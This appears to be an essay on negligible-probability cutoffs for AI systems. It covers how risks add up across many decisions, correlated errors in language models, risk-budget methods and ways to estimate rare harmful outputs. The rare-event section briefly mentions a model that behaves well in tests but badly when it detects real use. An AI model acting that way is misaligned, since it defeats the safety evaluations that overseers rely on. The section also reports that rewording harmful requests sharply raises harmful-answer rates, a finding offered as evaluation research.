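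Small probabilities can add up across moral theories even when they don't add up across decisions. If a system ignores a thousand rival theories, each with a credence of one in a million, it ignores a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of them is true. When many of these theories imply that the same act is wrong, the system should compare their combined credence with the cutoff. Otherwise, people could make any moral objection negligible by dividing it into enough slightly different theories.

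The shared-fact argument also depends on a credence being a measure of how likely a theory is to be true. Szabo and colleagues, who describe the firefighting robot, instead define it as the extent to which a society advocates the theory. On that definition, a credence of 0.01 measures support, not doubt about an unknown fact. If 1% of a system's billion users support a theory, 10 million people certainly support it. A cutoff for improbable events can't be used to decide whether the system may disregard them, because that is a question about how to treat minorities.

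### The same theory in different contexts

One might object that a shared fact can matter differently from case to case. The firefighting robot's two theories disagree about which room to enter in this fire, but would agree in many others. Szabo and colleagues note, for example, that the duty to save a person in immediate danger gives way if the robot could save two such people instead.

Suppose the theories disagree in half of all fires, and the robot has a credence of 1% in the theory of absolute duties. In one fire, the probability that the theory is true and would change the robot's choice is 0.5%. Over ten fires, the probability that the theory is true and would change at least one choice is 0.01 × (1 − 0.5<sup>10</sup>), which is just under 1%. The objection is correct that the probability can grow with the number of fires, but it can't exceed 1%, because that is the probability that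 the theory is true.

The probability can grow greatly across replies when a theory rarely matters. If a theory has a credence of one in a million and affects only one reply in a million, the probability that it is true and affects a particular reply is one in a trillion. Over a billion replies, the probability that it is true and affects at least one of them is about one in a million. The system should therefore compare the cutoff with its credence in the theory, not with the much smaller probability for a single reply. If that credence is low enough to ignore, it remains so however varied the contexts are. The same applies to a billion different muggers, because each may be honest or dishonest, but none can deliver unless the powers they claim exist.

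A more serious version of the objection is that morality may not come in whole theories. Moral particularists deny that general principles determine what is right in every situation. If they are correct, whether it is wrong to lie to a dying patient and whether it is wrong to lie to a customer may be separate questions, and small credences about each could add up. Kosonen leaves open the related question of whether choices count together only if they are relevantly similar, like attempts to stop the same asteroid, or also if they involve similarly small probabilities in very different contexts.

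But a system faces far fewer moral questions than it makes decisions. If its billion letters raised 10,000 independent questions, and the credence that the lie is terrible were one in a billion for each, the chance that at least one of the lies is terrible would be 1 in 100,000 instead of 63%. The true chance would probably be lower, since someone who is wrong about lying to patients is more likely to be wrong about lying to customers. So the objection gives some reason to lower the cutoff as a system takes on new kinds of work, but hardly any as it does more of the same work.

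### Errors within one model

Copies of a language model share the same weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so they also share its faults. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.31% of the runs. It passed 231 tasks every time and failed 147 every time, and those 147 account for about 70% of its failed runs. If each run had independently had a 58.31% chance of success, Astra would almost certainly not have had the same result all 20 times on any task.

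Models with similar success rates can differ greatly in this respect. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.37% of the runs, but there were only 68 tasks that it always passed and only 31 that it always failed. An overall error rate therefore doesn't show whether errors will be spread over all users or fall repeatedly on those who ask for the same thing.

A model can fail a task 20 times even if its runs don't influence one another. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that independent samples from one model have correlated errors because some questions are harder than others. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) separated the effect of question difficulty from that of influence between runs. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to 529 numerical estimation questions, about 350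 per model per question, and split each error into the model's average error on that question and the remainder.

For the typical model, the average error on each question accounted for 91% of the variation in its errors. The remainder behaved like independent noise, so the result resembles the mixed case above. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced the error by only 1.7%, whereas averaging would have reduced it by 74% to 79% if the answers had no shared error. Letting copies of a model debate the question made them agree much more but left the shared error almost unchanged. Fortuna and Bertalanič don't identify the cause of the shared error, which could include similar training text or features of the questions themselves. Most of the models were small by current standards.

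*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) reports an even closer connection in yes-or-no judgments. Li and Hai asked 28 models to check facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and common misconceptions, and collected 174,384 votes. When they asked the same model again with some randomness in its answers, the estimated correlation between its errors had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Their method can't estimate a correlation for models that nearly always vote the same way.

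Other results show more variation. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a corresponding correlation of 0.78 for Anthropic's Sonnet. On the same 50 tasks, the share whose results differed between runs ranged from 18% for one model to 46% for Sonnet.

### Errors across models

Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more alike when two models came from the same company or had the same architecture. They were also more alike when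 both models were more accurate, even if the models were otherwise unrelated, so the errors of competing models may become less independent as the models improve.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to select a quarter of the applicants for interview. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen at random, the figure would have been 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.3%. Some of these shared rejections may be justified, because a weak applicant should do badly everywhere. But applying to 20 firms does little to protect an applicant whom the models misjudge in the same way.

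Later studies mostly agree but differ on how strong the effect is. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The effect was weaker in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), where models from different lineages agreed on 43.9% of their shared errors, 11.6 percentage points above chance. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), a study of four coding agents, 7 of 50 tasks misled at least three of the agents, but many failures were specific to one model.

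Li and Hai estimate an average correlation of about 0.6 between open-weight models (those that anyone can download) from different families. By their formula, if each model were right 80% of the time and all the correlations were 0.6, an infinitely large committee of models would still be wrong about 14% of the time. A regulator that adds up risks across the industry therefore can't assume that different companies' models fail independently.

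### What clustering does to a tiny risk

These studies all measured common errors, and the correlations they found may not hold for one-in-a-billion accidents. A fatal reply might come from a fault that every copy shares, or from an odd coincidence in one user's circumstances. For a given average risk per reply, shared faults make it less likely that anyone is harmed, but more people are harmed if such a fault does cause an accident.

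Suppose a model gives a billion replies by answering a million different questions a thousand times each. It always answers a given question the same way, and each question has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of getting a fatal answer. The probability of at least one fatal answer is then about 0.1%, rather than the 63% it would be if all billion replies were independent. But a fatal answer would go to a thousand people.

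Each new version of a model adds another chance of a dangerous defect. If each version had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of one, the probability that at least one of 50 versions had such a defect would be about 4.9%. The real figure would probably be lower for the same average risk, since successive versions share much of their training data and are likely to share faults too. A developer can also test a model for defects before releasing it, and a defect found in one copy is present in all of them, but no such test can settle whether a moral theory is true.

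## How is a volume-relative cutoff calculated?

The simplest method is to divide the risk budget equally, as Borel did for his terrestrial scale. If a system may ignore a total probability of ε over N decisions, its cutoff for each decision is ε/N.

This works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities (the union bound, or Boole's inequality). If a system ignores a harm only where its probability is at most ε/N, the ignored probabilities add up to at most N × ε/N = ε. The chance that any of the ignored harms happens is therefore also at most ε.

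The union bound holds whether or not the events are independent. When two harms can happen together, the sum counts that possibility twice, so it may overstate the chance of at least one harm but can't understate it. *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) likewise notes that dividing an error budget among statistical tests limits the chance of any false positive, however the tests are related.

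If the chances are independent, the exact cutoff is the p that solves 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup> = ε, which is

p = 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>1/N</sup>.

The exact formula gives a slightly higher cutoff than ε/N, but there is little reason to prefer it. With many decisions, the difference is about 0.005% for a budget of 1 in 10,000 and only about 5% for a budget of 1 in 10. For a year of decisions at a billion a day, computing the exact formula in ordinary double-precision arithmetic gives an answer about 19% too low, because the computer can't store numbers so close to 1 precisely.

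The union bound can greatly overstate the total risk when failures tend to happen together. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) calculated by how much in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*. If no two failures can happen together, the bound is exact. If the failures are independent and the risk budget ε is 1%, the true total is still above 0.99%. If all N failures always happen together, the true total is only ε/N, so almost the whole budget goes unused.

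An engineer who overstates a risk usually uses more fuel or time than necessary. If a system overstates a risk when it sets its cutoff, it has to consider remote possibilities it could have ignored, such as the moral theory in the previous section on which every polite lie is as bad as a killing.

### From one decision to a year

Take Buffon's 1 in 10,000 as the risk budget, purely for illustration, and suppose that a system makes a billion decisions a day.

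| Decisions counted | N | Cutoff (ε/N) | Similar proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | 1 | 10<sup>−4</sup> | Buffon |
| One user's 100,000 requests | 10<sup>5</sup> | 10<sup>−9</sup> | Tarsney |
| All decisions in a day | 10<sup>9</sup> | 10<sup>−13</sup> | none |
| All decisions in a year | 3.65 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 2.7 × 10<sup>−16</sup> | Monton |

The cutoff for a year is within a factor of two of Monton's 5 × 10<sup>−16</sup>, but this is a coincidence and doesn't support his figure, because the cutoff depends on ε as much as on N. A budget of 1 in 100 would give 2.7 × 10<sup>−14</sup>, and 1 in a million would give 2.7 × 10<sup>−18</sup>. With the original budget and 5 billion replies a day, the earlier estimate for ChatGPT, the cutoff for a year would be about 5.5 × 10<sup>−17</sup>, or about a ninth of Monton's.

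### Decisions that carry no risk

As with the spelling questions, dividing the budget by every decision makes the cutoff too low when most decisions are harmless. Suppose only 100,000 of the year's 365 billion decisions carry any chance of a particular harm, at 10<sup>−12</sup> each. The total is 10<sup>−7</sup>, a thousandth of the 10<sup>−4</sup> budget, yet each chance is about 3,650 times the cutoff of 2.7 × 10<sup>−16</sup>. Dividing the budget by only the 100,000 decisions that carry the risk gives a cutoff of 10<sup>−4</sup>/10<sup>5</sup> = 10<sup>−9</sup>, so the system may ignore the harm.

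Counting exposures is one way to divide the budget unequally, which the union bound allows as long as the shares total no more than ε. Ono and colleagues give the example of a racing driver who wants to finish as fast as possible with less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. The driver does better to go close to the wall at the corner, where this shortens the path, and stay well clear on the straight, where going close gains nothing, than to keep the same distance throughout. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, add that shares fixed in advance often make a plan too cautious, since the best division can change as conditions do. An AI system can give its spelling questions no share, because they contain no risk to ignore, and keep the whole budget for its exposures.

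The probability of harm may also differ between exposures. Suppose 99,999 of them each carry a chance of 10<sup>−12</sup> and one carries a chance of 10<sup>−8</sup>. The system has to consider that one under the exposure-based cutoff, because its chance is ten times the cutoff, but under the aggregate test it may ignore the harm everywhere, because the total is only about 1.1 × 10<sup>−7</sup>.

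But the aggregate test is sometimes stricter. If the unusual exposure carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, the total exceeds the budget and the system must consider the harm in all 100,000 cases, even though the other 99,999 have a combined chance of only 1 in 10 million. The exposure-based cutoff requires the system to consider the harm only in the unusual case.

A designer could get the more sensible answer in both cases by ranking the exposures from least to most likely and letting the system ignore them in that order until the ignored probabilities add up to ε. But the system would have to treat equally likely exposures the same way. Otherwise it might ignore a danger to some patients and consider the same danger to others.

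The aggregate test has a further advantage if the designer estimates the total risk directly instead of adding up the separate chances. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) compares the two approaches in examples about steering a vehicle and managing a fishery, and shows that the sum makes a policy look riskier than it is. The sum is too high because it neglects correlations, according to *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023). The overestimate could be very large for an AI model, since all its copies share the same faults.

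### When nobody knows N

A developer rarely knows in advance how many decisions a system will make. Statisticians have a similar problem when they test hypotheses one at a time without knowing how many they will test, as in clinical trials that keep adding treatments. They want to limit the probability of even one false positive over the whole series.

*Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) describes two ways to divide an error budget among tests. Statisticians can assume a maximum number of tests and give each an equal share, but this leaves nothing for any test beyond the maximum. An AI system that passed its assumed maximum would likewise have a cutoff of zero, so it could not ignore any probability, however small. Alternatively, statisticians can give each test a smaller share than the last, with the shares shrinking fast enough that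 their total never exceeds the budget, however many tests they run.

One convenient choice is to give the nth decision a cutoff of 6ε/(π²n²). Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6, the cutoffs for an endless run of decisions then add up to exactly ε. *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019) uses a more general form, in which the nth share of the total is proportional to 1/n<sup>c</sup> for some c above 1.

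The disadvantage is that the cutoff falls very steeply. With a budget of 1 in 10,000, the system could ignore a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing somebody in its first decision, and the first ten decisions would use up 94% of the budget. At a billion decisions a day, the cutoff would drop within 41 seconds below 2.7 × 10<sup>−16</sup>, which is each decision's share if the budget is split equally over a year. By the billionth decision, the cutoff would be about 6 × 10<sup>−23</sup>. It would be about 1.7 × 10<sup>−19</sup> with a series that falls more slowly (c = 1.6), and 10<sup>−13</sup> with an equal split over a billion decisions.

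No other series of falling cutoffs avoids this problem entirely. If the cutoffs never rise, the first n are all at least as large as the nth, and together they can't exceed ε, so the nth is at most ε/n. At the nth decision, a system that doesn't know when it will stop therefore can't have a higher cutoff than one that knew it would make n decisions and divided ε equally among them. Such low cutoffs make it hard for later statistical tests to detect real effects, and they would force an AI system to take almost every remote possibility into account in its later decisions.

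The cutoff falls much less steeply if it is lowered once a day instead of after every decision. Suppose day k gets a budget of 6ε/(π²k²), divided equally among that day's billion decisions. The cutoff is then 6.1 × 10<sup>−14</sup> on the first day. On day 15 it drops below the cutoff given by dividing ε equally among a year's decisions, and after a year it is 4.6 × 10<sup>−19</sup>. Users on the same day get the same treatment, but the designer has to predict each day's volume.

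A budget that renews every day would keep the cutoff at 10<sup>−13</sup>, but the total risk could grow to 3.6% in a year.

### Keeping a ledger

The system could also record how much risk it has ignored so far. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) describes a similar method for statistical tests, in which each test subtracts its share from a pool that may never fall below zero. An AI system could subtract a harm's probability from such a pool each time it ignored that harm. Once the pool was empty, the system would have to consider the harm at its real probability in every later decision.

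*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) studies similar ledgers for differential privacy, which adds random noise to answers about a database so that they reveal little about any one person. Each answer still leaks a little information, and the analyst may choose the next question, or decide to stop, based on earlier answers, so nobody knows beforehand how much will leak in total. The paper distinguishes a filter, which stops the analysis before the privacy loss exceeds a preset budget, from an odometer, which only tracks the loss.

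Adding up the losses works for both. More sophisticated formulas give a lower total when the analyst fixes the number of questions and the loss from each in advance, but Rogers and colleagues show that an analyst who decides these along the way can't always rely on them. An AI agent's later decisions also depend on its earlier ones, so addition seems the safer choice for its ledger. The agent should calculate each probability it subtracts given what has already happened.

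A ledger deducts nothing for harmless decisions, so in the earlier example with 100,000 exposures, the system would use only a thousandth of its budget in a year. But a system that keeps a ledger may treat people differently merely because of when they arrive. If each of a billion daily decisions has a 10<sup>−15</sup> chance of harming a patient, the system uses 10<sup>−6</sup> a day and exhausts its annual budget of 10<sup>−4</sup> in 100 days. It ignores the risk to a patient on day 99 but considers the same risk to a patient on day 101. Under the aggregate test, the year's total of 3.65 × 10<sup>−4</sup> is over budget, so the system considers the risk to both.

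The ledger also has to subtract for a shared fact only once. If the system subtracted one in a billion for the moral theory about lying every time it wrote a letter, it would use up its budget after 100,000 letters.

The following table compares the methods for a budget of 1 in 10,000 and a billion decisions a day.

| Method | Cutoff at the billionth decision | Most risk ignored in a year | Main drawback |
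|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split over a year | 2.7 × 10<sup>−16</sup> | 0.01% | Requires knowing N |
| Equal split, renewed daily | 10<sup>−13</sup> | 3.6% | The total keeps growing |
| Falling by decision (1/n²) | 6 × 10<sup>−23</sup> | 0.01% | Early decisions get nearly everything |
| Falling by day (1/k²) | 6 × 10<sup>−14</sup> | 0.01% | Later users get a much lower cutoff |
| Ledger | Whatever is left in the pool | 0.01% | Requires an estimate of every ignored chance |

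### Aircraft

Aviation regulators obtained one of their best-known figures by dividing a total risk limit equally among possible kinds of failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document for aircraft manufacturers, describes the history. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated that a tenth of these accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems, so they set a limit of 10<sup>−7</sup> per flight hour for all such causes together. Because adding up every possible catastrophic failure was impractical, they assumed that there were no more than 100 kinds and allowed each an equal share, 10<sup>−9</sup> per flight hour.

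The N in this calculation is the number of kinds of failure, not the number of flights. A developer who wanted one budget to cover 100 kinds of harm from an AI system would have to divide that budget by 100 as well as by the number of decisions. In the earlier example, this would lower the cutoff for a year to 2.7 × 10<sup>−18</sup>.

The FAA still uses 10<sup>−9</sup> per flight hour as a guideline for when a failure is "extremely improbable". It also defines this term in words, as a failure that nobody expects to happen during the entire operational life of all airplanes of a given type. Whether a failure at the guideline rate fits this definition depends on how many hours those airplanes fly. If they fly 90 million hours in total, a failure with a rate of 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour has about a 9% chance of ever happening, which arguably fits the definition. If they flew ten times as many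 hours, the chance would be 59%, so the hourly rate would have to be lower to fit.

The FAA says it aimed to cover every airplane subject to the standard, but it approves one type at a time, so in practice it counts only the airplanes of that type. This is much like giving each version of an AI model its own budget. The FAA also warns manufacturers not to rely on the number alone. With few exceptions, it doesn't accept that a catastrophe is extremely improbable if a single failure could cause it, and it asks manufacturers to check whether supposedly independent failures could have a common cause.

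### Encryption keys

Cryptographers do the calculation in reverse, starting with an acceptable probability that an attack succeeds and working out how many messages one secret key may protect. *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms* (Günther, Thomson and Wood, 2026), a draft guide for internet engineers, leaves the choice of probability to each application. In one of its examples, the acceptable probability is 2<sup>−50</sup>, or about one in a quadrillion, and messages are up to about 1,500 bytes long. AES-GCM, a common encryption method, can then encrypt about 6 billion messages with one key.

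With this encryption method, an attacker's chance of breaking confidentiality grows roughly with the square of the amount of data, because the risk comes from pairs of encrypted blocks. Doubling the number of messages roughly quadruples the risk, so an engineer who assumed a constant risk per message would set the wrong limit. AI systems may have similar risks, such as two agents changing the same medical record at once. A billion decisions contain about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> pairs. If any pair could clash, keeping the total risk to 1 in 10,000 would require the probability of a clash to be no more than about 2 × 10<sup>−22</sup> per pair.

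Engineers can replace a key before it reaches its limit, but the risk from the old key remains. Günther and colleagues forbid applying single-key limits to systems with several keys, because the chance that an attacker breaks at least one key can be as high as the chance for one key multiplied by the number of keys. Similarly, if a risk budget renews every day, the total risk can reach the daily budget multiplied by the number of days.

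### Robots

Ono and colleagues built a robot planner that accepts instructions with several risk limits. In their main example, a passenger wants to fly from Provincetown to Bedford in a small automated aircraft and pass through a scenic area on the way. The passenger allows a 1% chance of failing to reach these places as planned, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. Engineers call such a limit a joint chance constraint because it applies to the whole trip rather than to each moment. The planner divides each limit among the individual requirements and looks for the most efficient route that satisfies them all.

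These precedents support the arithmetic of a volume-relative cutoff, but they limit how often failures may happen rather than let a decision-maker ignore unlikely ones. An aircraft engineer who meets the 10<sup>−9</sup> guideline has studied the failure and designed against it. If the estimated rate is too high, the design fails the standard, however useful the airplane would be. An agent with a cutoff ignores any probability below it, but may accept a larger one if the benefits are great enough.

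The robot planner is closer to probability discounting than the aviation rules are. Once a route satisfies the limits, the planner gives no weight to extra safety in itself, so it might use up the whole risk allowance to save a minute. Ono and colleagues contrast this with planners that attach a large penalty to failure and weigh it against other goals, which is closer to maximising expected value but can't guarantee that the chance of failure stays below a given level. The robot planner still has to include the small risk in its calculations to check whether a route is allowed.

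### Who chooses the budget?

Somebody still has to choose ε, because these calculations don't show what it should be. In *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly*, Gurevich and Passmore (2011) discuss when an event is too improbable to attribute to chance, and they assume that each field has an agreed cutoff. They expect the cutoff to differ between fields and to change with experience. For example, if courts used such cutoffs, convictions that DNA evidence later overturned would be a reason to lower some of them, and confessions by people the courts had let go could be a reason to raise others.

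Razdan would let an AI system's designers set the cutoff and adjust it to the context, for instance where people often try to deceive the system. Razdan also suggests that a group of independent agents could safely consider smaller probabilities than a single agent could, because a majority of them is much less likely to fail at the same time. This benefit depends heavily on the agents being independent. Copies of one model, and even rival models, often make the same mistakes, so a group of them would probably gain much less than Razdan's calculation implies.

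It seems reasonable to let people choose a budget when they bear most of the risk themselves, like a passenger who accepts a 1% chance of missing a scenic view. But a developer that ignores a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a user saves money by endangering other people, which is a reason to have a regulator choose the budget, or at least to make the developer publish it. The British regulators started from the existing accident rate, which outsiders can check. But they assumed that this rate was acceptable, much as Buffon assumed that a danger is negligible if a calm man doesn't think about it.

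Smaller budgets for worse harms have ample precedent. The passenger to Bedford allows a chance of missing the trip's goals that is 10,000 times the allowed chance of flying into a storm. Under the FAA's guidance, a failure that causes some passengers physical discomfort may happen about once in 1,000 flight hours. The limit is 10<sup>−5</sup> per hour for failures that may injure people, 10<sup>−7</sup> for those that may kill a few, and 10<sup>−9</sup> for those that cause multiple deaths. A developer could set a budget of 1 in 100 for lost money, 1 in 10,000 for a death and one in a million for a disaster that kills thousands. Dividing these by 365 billion exposures gives cutoffs of 2.7 × 10<sup>−14</sup>, 2.7 × 10<sup>−16</sup> and 2.7 × 10<sup>−18</sup>.

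The FAA's worst category begins at two deaths, so a failure that kills 500 people has the same probability limit as one that kills two. An AI developer may want to add categories for larger disasters, but the scale has to end somewhere if the system is to keep ignoring Pascal's mugger. The developer therefore has to choose a worst category and accept that every outcome in it will have the same limit, however bad it is.

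## Can anyone estimate probabilities that small?

A cutoff is useful only if someone can tell whether a probability is above or below it. The previous section's cutoff for a year of decisions was 2.7 × 10<sup>−16</sup>. The most direct way to show that a harm is rarer than that is to run the system very many times and see whether the harm happens.

### The rule of three

Suppose a developer runs n independent tests, each with a probability p of failing. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−np</sup> when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. If p were greater than 3/n, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper limit on p, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure the limit is 1%, and after 3 million it is one in a million.

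A developer would need about 1.1 × 10<sup>16</sup> tests without a failure to support a cutoff of 2.7 × 10<sup>−16</sup>. At a billion tests a day, that would take 30,000 years. A risk budget of ε over N decisions requires 3N/ε such tests, so a budget of 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000 tests for every decision the system will make. A clinic that wants only 1,000 replies could run the 30 million tests it would need, but a company whose system makes 365 billion decisions a year could not run enough.

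Real use also counts as testing, if somebody notices every failure. After a year of 365 billion decisions without a failure, the upper limit on the probability of failure would be about 8 × 10<sup>−12</sup> per decision. At that rate, three failures would still be expected in the next year. More decisions help only if they are independent, and asking a model the same question again provides little new evidence if it always answers the same way.

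### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Researchers can get more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this using a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it in some harmful way. A language model assigns a probability to every possible output, so researchers can calculate the chance of a particular harmful sentence even if the model never writes it.

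Jones and colleagues then look at how this probability grows among the riskiest queries. Suppose the top 1% of queries have a probability of at least 10<sup>−8</sup> and the top 0.1% have at least 10<sup>−6</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. They assume it shrinks by the same fraction with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 4.5 for 10,000 queries and about 3.4 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should therefore have a probability of roughly 1 in 2,400. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten riskiest queries in the test set.

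In their main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They missed by a factor of about 50 on average, so some must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

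Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 queries would produce the harmful sentence, which is the kind of total the aggregate test needs. They found that this total can be high even when no single query is very risky. With 1,000 test queries, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. Such an error could make a true total of 1 in 1,000 look like 1 in 20,000, which a developer with a budget of 1 in 10,000 would ignore.

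These forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test set. Going from 1,000 test queries to 365 billion decisions means extrapolating by a factor of 365 million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, but nobody can easily check whether the trend continues that far. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, whereas people who want to misuse a model change their approach when the first one fails.

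*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the same forecasting approach to other kinds of AI agents. It also tries to make the agents easier to forecast by training them so that their results on a small set of tasks predict their worst result on a much larger set.

### Making rare outputs common

Another approach, which statisticians call importance sampling, is to make the rare output more common, count how often it appears, and then correct for the change. Suppose one input in a million triggers the output. A researcher could sample so that those inputs appear 10,000 times as often, see the output in about 1% of samples, and divide that rate by 10,000.

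*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced this problem for language models. Wu and Hilton point out that ordinary random samples can't distinguish a probability of 10<sup>−10</sup> from 10<sup>−20</sup>, because in both cases the samples will almost certainly contain no failures. They tested methods for estimating how often a random input makes a model output a particular token, using models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times per estimate. To check the estimates, they ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs and chose tokens with measured probabilities between 10<sup>−9</sup> and 10<sup>−5</sup>.

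One of their methods uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally before it picks a token. The researchers split the activations from each of 65,536 real runs into two parts, then paired every first part with every second part to get 4.3 billion artificial runs. The result is reliable only if the two parts are independent.

Importance sampling did better than this method, and both did better than ordinary sampling. But importance sampling doesn't work if nobody can find inputs that trigger the output. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that finding an input with a given result is practically impossible. A similar problem could arise with a model that behaves well in tests and badly only when it detects signs of real use.

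In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They alter the model's activations to make it less likely to refuse, sample answers from the altered model, and correct the estimate for the change. On 313 harmful requests, their estimates mostly agreed with ordinary sampling and needed a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always picked the most likely next token. When its answers were sampled randomly 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

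The estimates changed enormously when the researchers reworded a request. The model Phi-4 had an estimated probability of 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> of giving a harmful answer to a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. Another wording of the question raised the estimate to 1.5 × 10<sup>−3</sup>, about 300 million times higher. For a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewording raised the estimate from zero to 14%. A developer who tested only the original wording could conclude that the probability of harm was below almost any cutoff, although a user who worded the request differently might have a one-in-seven chance of getting a harmful answer.

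A third method breaks one small probability into several larger ones. A one-in-a-billion event can be treated as nine steps in a row, each with a 1 in 10 chance once the previous step has happened. The researcher keeps the runs that come closest to the rare output, makes slightly different copies of them, and repeats this until some runs produce that output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies this method to activations in the same small models that Wu and Hilton used. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to models whose internals the tester can't see.

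Parulekar and Liu found that each method made different errors. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. The method that recombines activations overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Their own method was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. For setting a cutoff, an estimate of zero is the worst of these errors, because it is below every cutoff and so always permits the system to ignore the harm. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence and warn against treating them as a safety guarantee.

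The following table shows how far researchers have checked these methods against direct sampling.

| Work | What it estimates | How far the check goes |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | The riskiest of many queries, and the total risk | Up to 1,000 times as many queries as in the test set |
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful answers to one request | About 10<sup>−4</sup>, with 10,000 answers per request |
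| *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) | A rare output after one prompt | 9 × 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| Wu and Hilton | One token, in tiny models | 10<sup>−9</sup>, with 4.3 billion inputs |
| Parulekar and Liu | One token, in tiny models | 10<sup>−9</sup>, with the same reference data |

The check at the lowest probability is weak. An output with a probability of 10<sup>−9</sup> should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the reference figure has a standard error of about 48%. That probability is also nearly 4 million times larger than 2.7 × 10<sup>−16</sup>. At higher probabilities, the results in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* are fairly good. Most versions of its method came within about 10% to 45% of the true value, although a few gave an estimate of zero in up to 5% of runs.

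### Probabilities that a model states itself

All of these experiments measure how often a model does something. A system that applies a cutoff to each decision would also have to estimate probabilities in the world, such as the chance that a patient has a rare allergy. Its estimates are well calibrated if events it gives a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time. The experiments in the table don't test calibration, so they give no reason to trust a model's estimate of a one-in-a-billion probability.

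Checking such statements would be as hard as testing the system directly. An examiner would need to check about 3 billion of these statements to show that the events' average probability was no higher than one in a billion, even if none of the events happened.

A good record on ordinary forecasts wouldn't show that a system can estimate such small probabilities either. A common scoring method squares the difference between the estimated and the true probability. A system that estimates one in a million when the truth is one in a thousand then loses only about a millionth of a point per forecast, although it is wrong by a factor of 1,000. Wu and Hilton avoid this problem by scoring their methods on the ratio between the estimate and the truth.

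Such errors matter more with a cutoff than without one. An agent that maximises expected value and underestimates a risk by a factor of ten gives it a tenth of the proper weight, but an agent with a cutoff may give it no weight at all. The aggregate test has an advantage because a developer can estimate the total from outside, without relying on the system's own estimate in each case.

### When the reasoning may be wrong

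Engineers can estimate a very small probability without testing it directly if they multiply larger probabilities. Suppose a fatal reply reaches a patient only if a model makes a mistake and two separate checks both miss it, and each of these three failures has a probability of 1 in 100,000. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three happen is 10<sup>−15</sup>. The developer can support each of the three probabilities with 300,000 tests in which no failure occurs.

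But suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the checks share the model's faults, so that they miss every mistake it makes. The probability of a fatal reply is then

0.999 × 10<sup>−15</sup> + 0.001 × 10<sup>−5</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−8</sup>.

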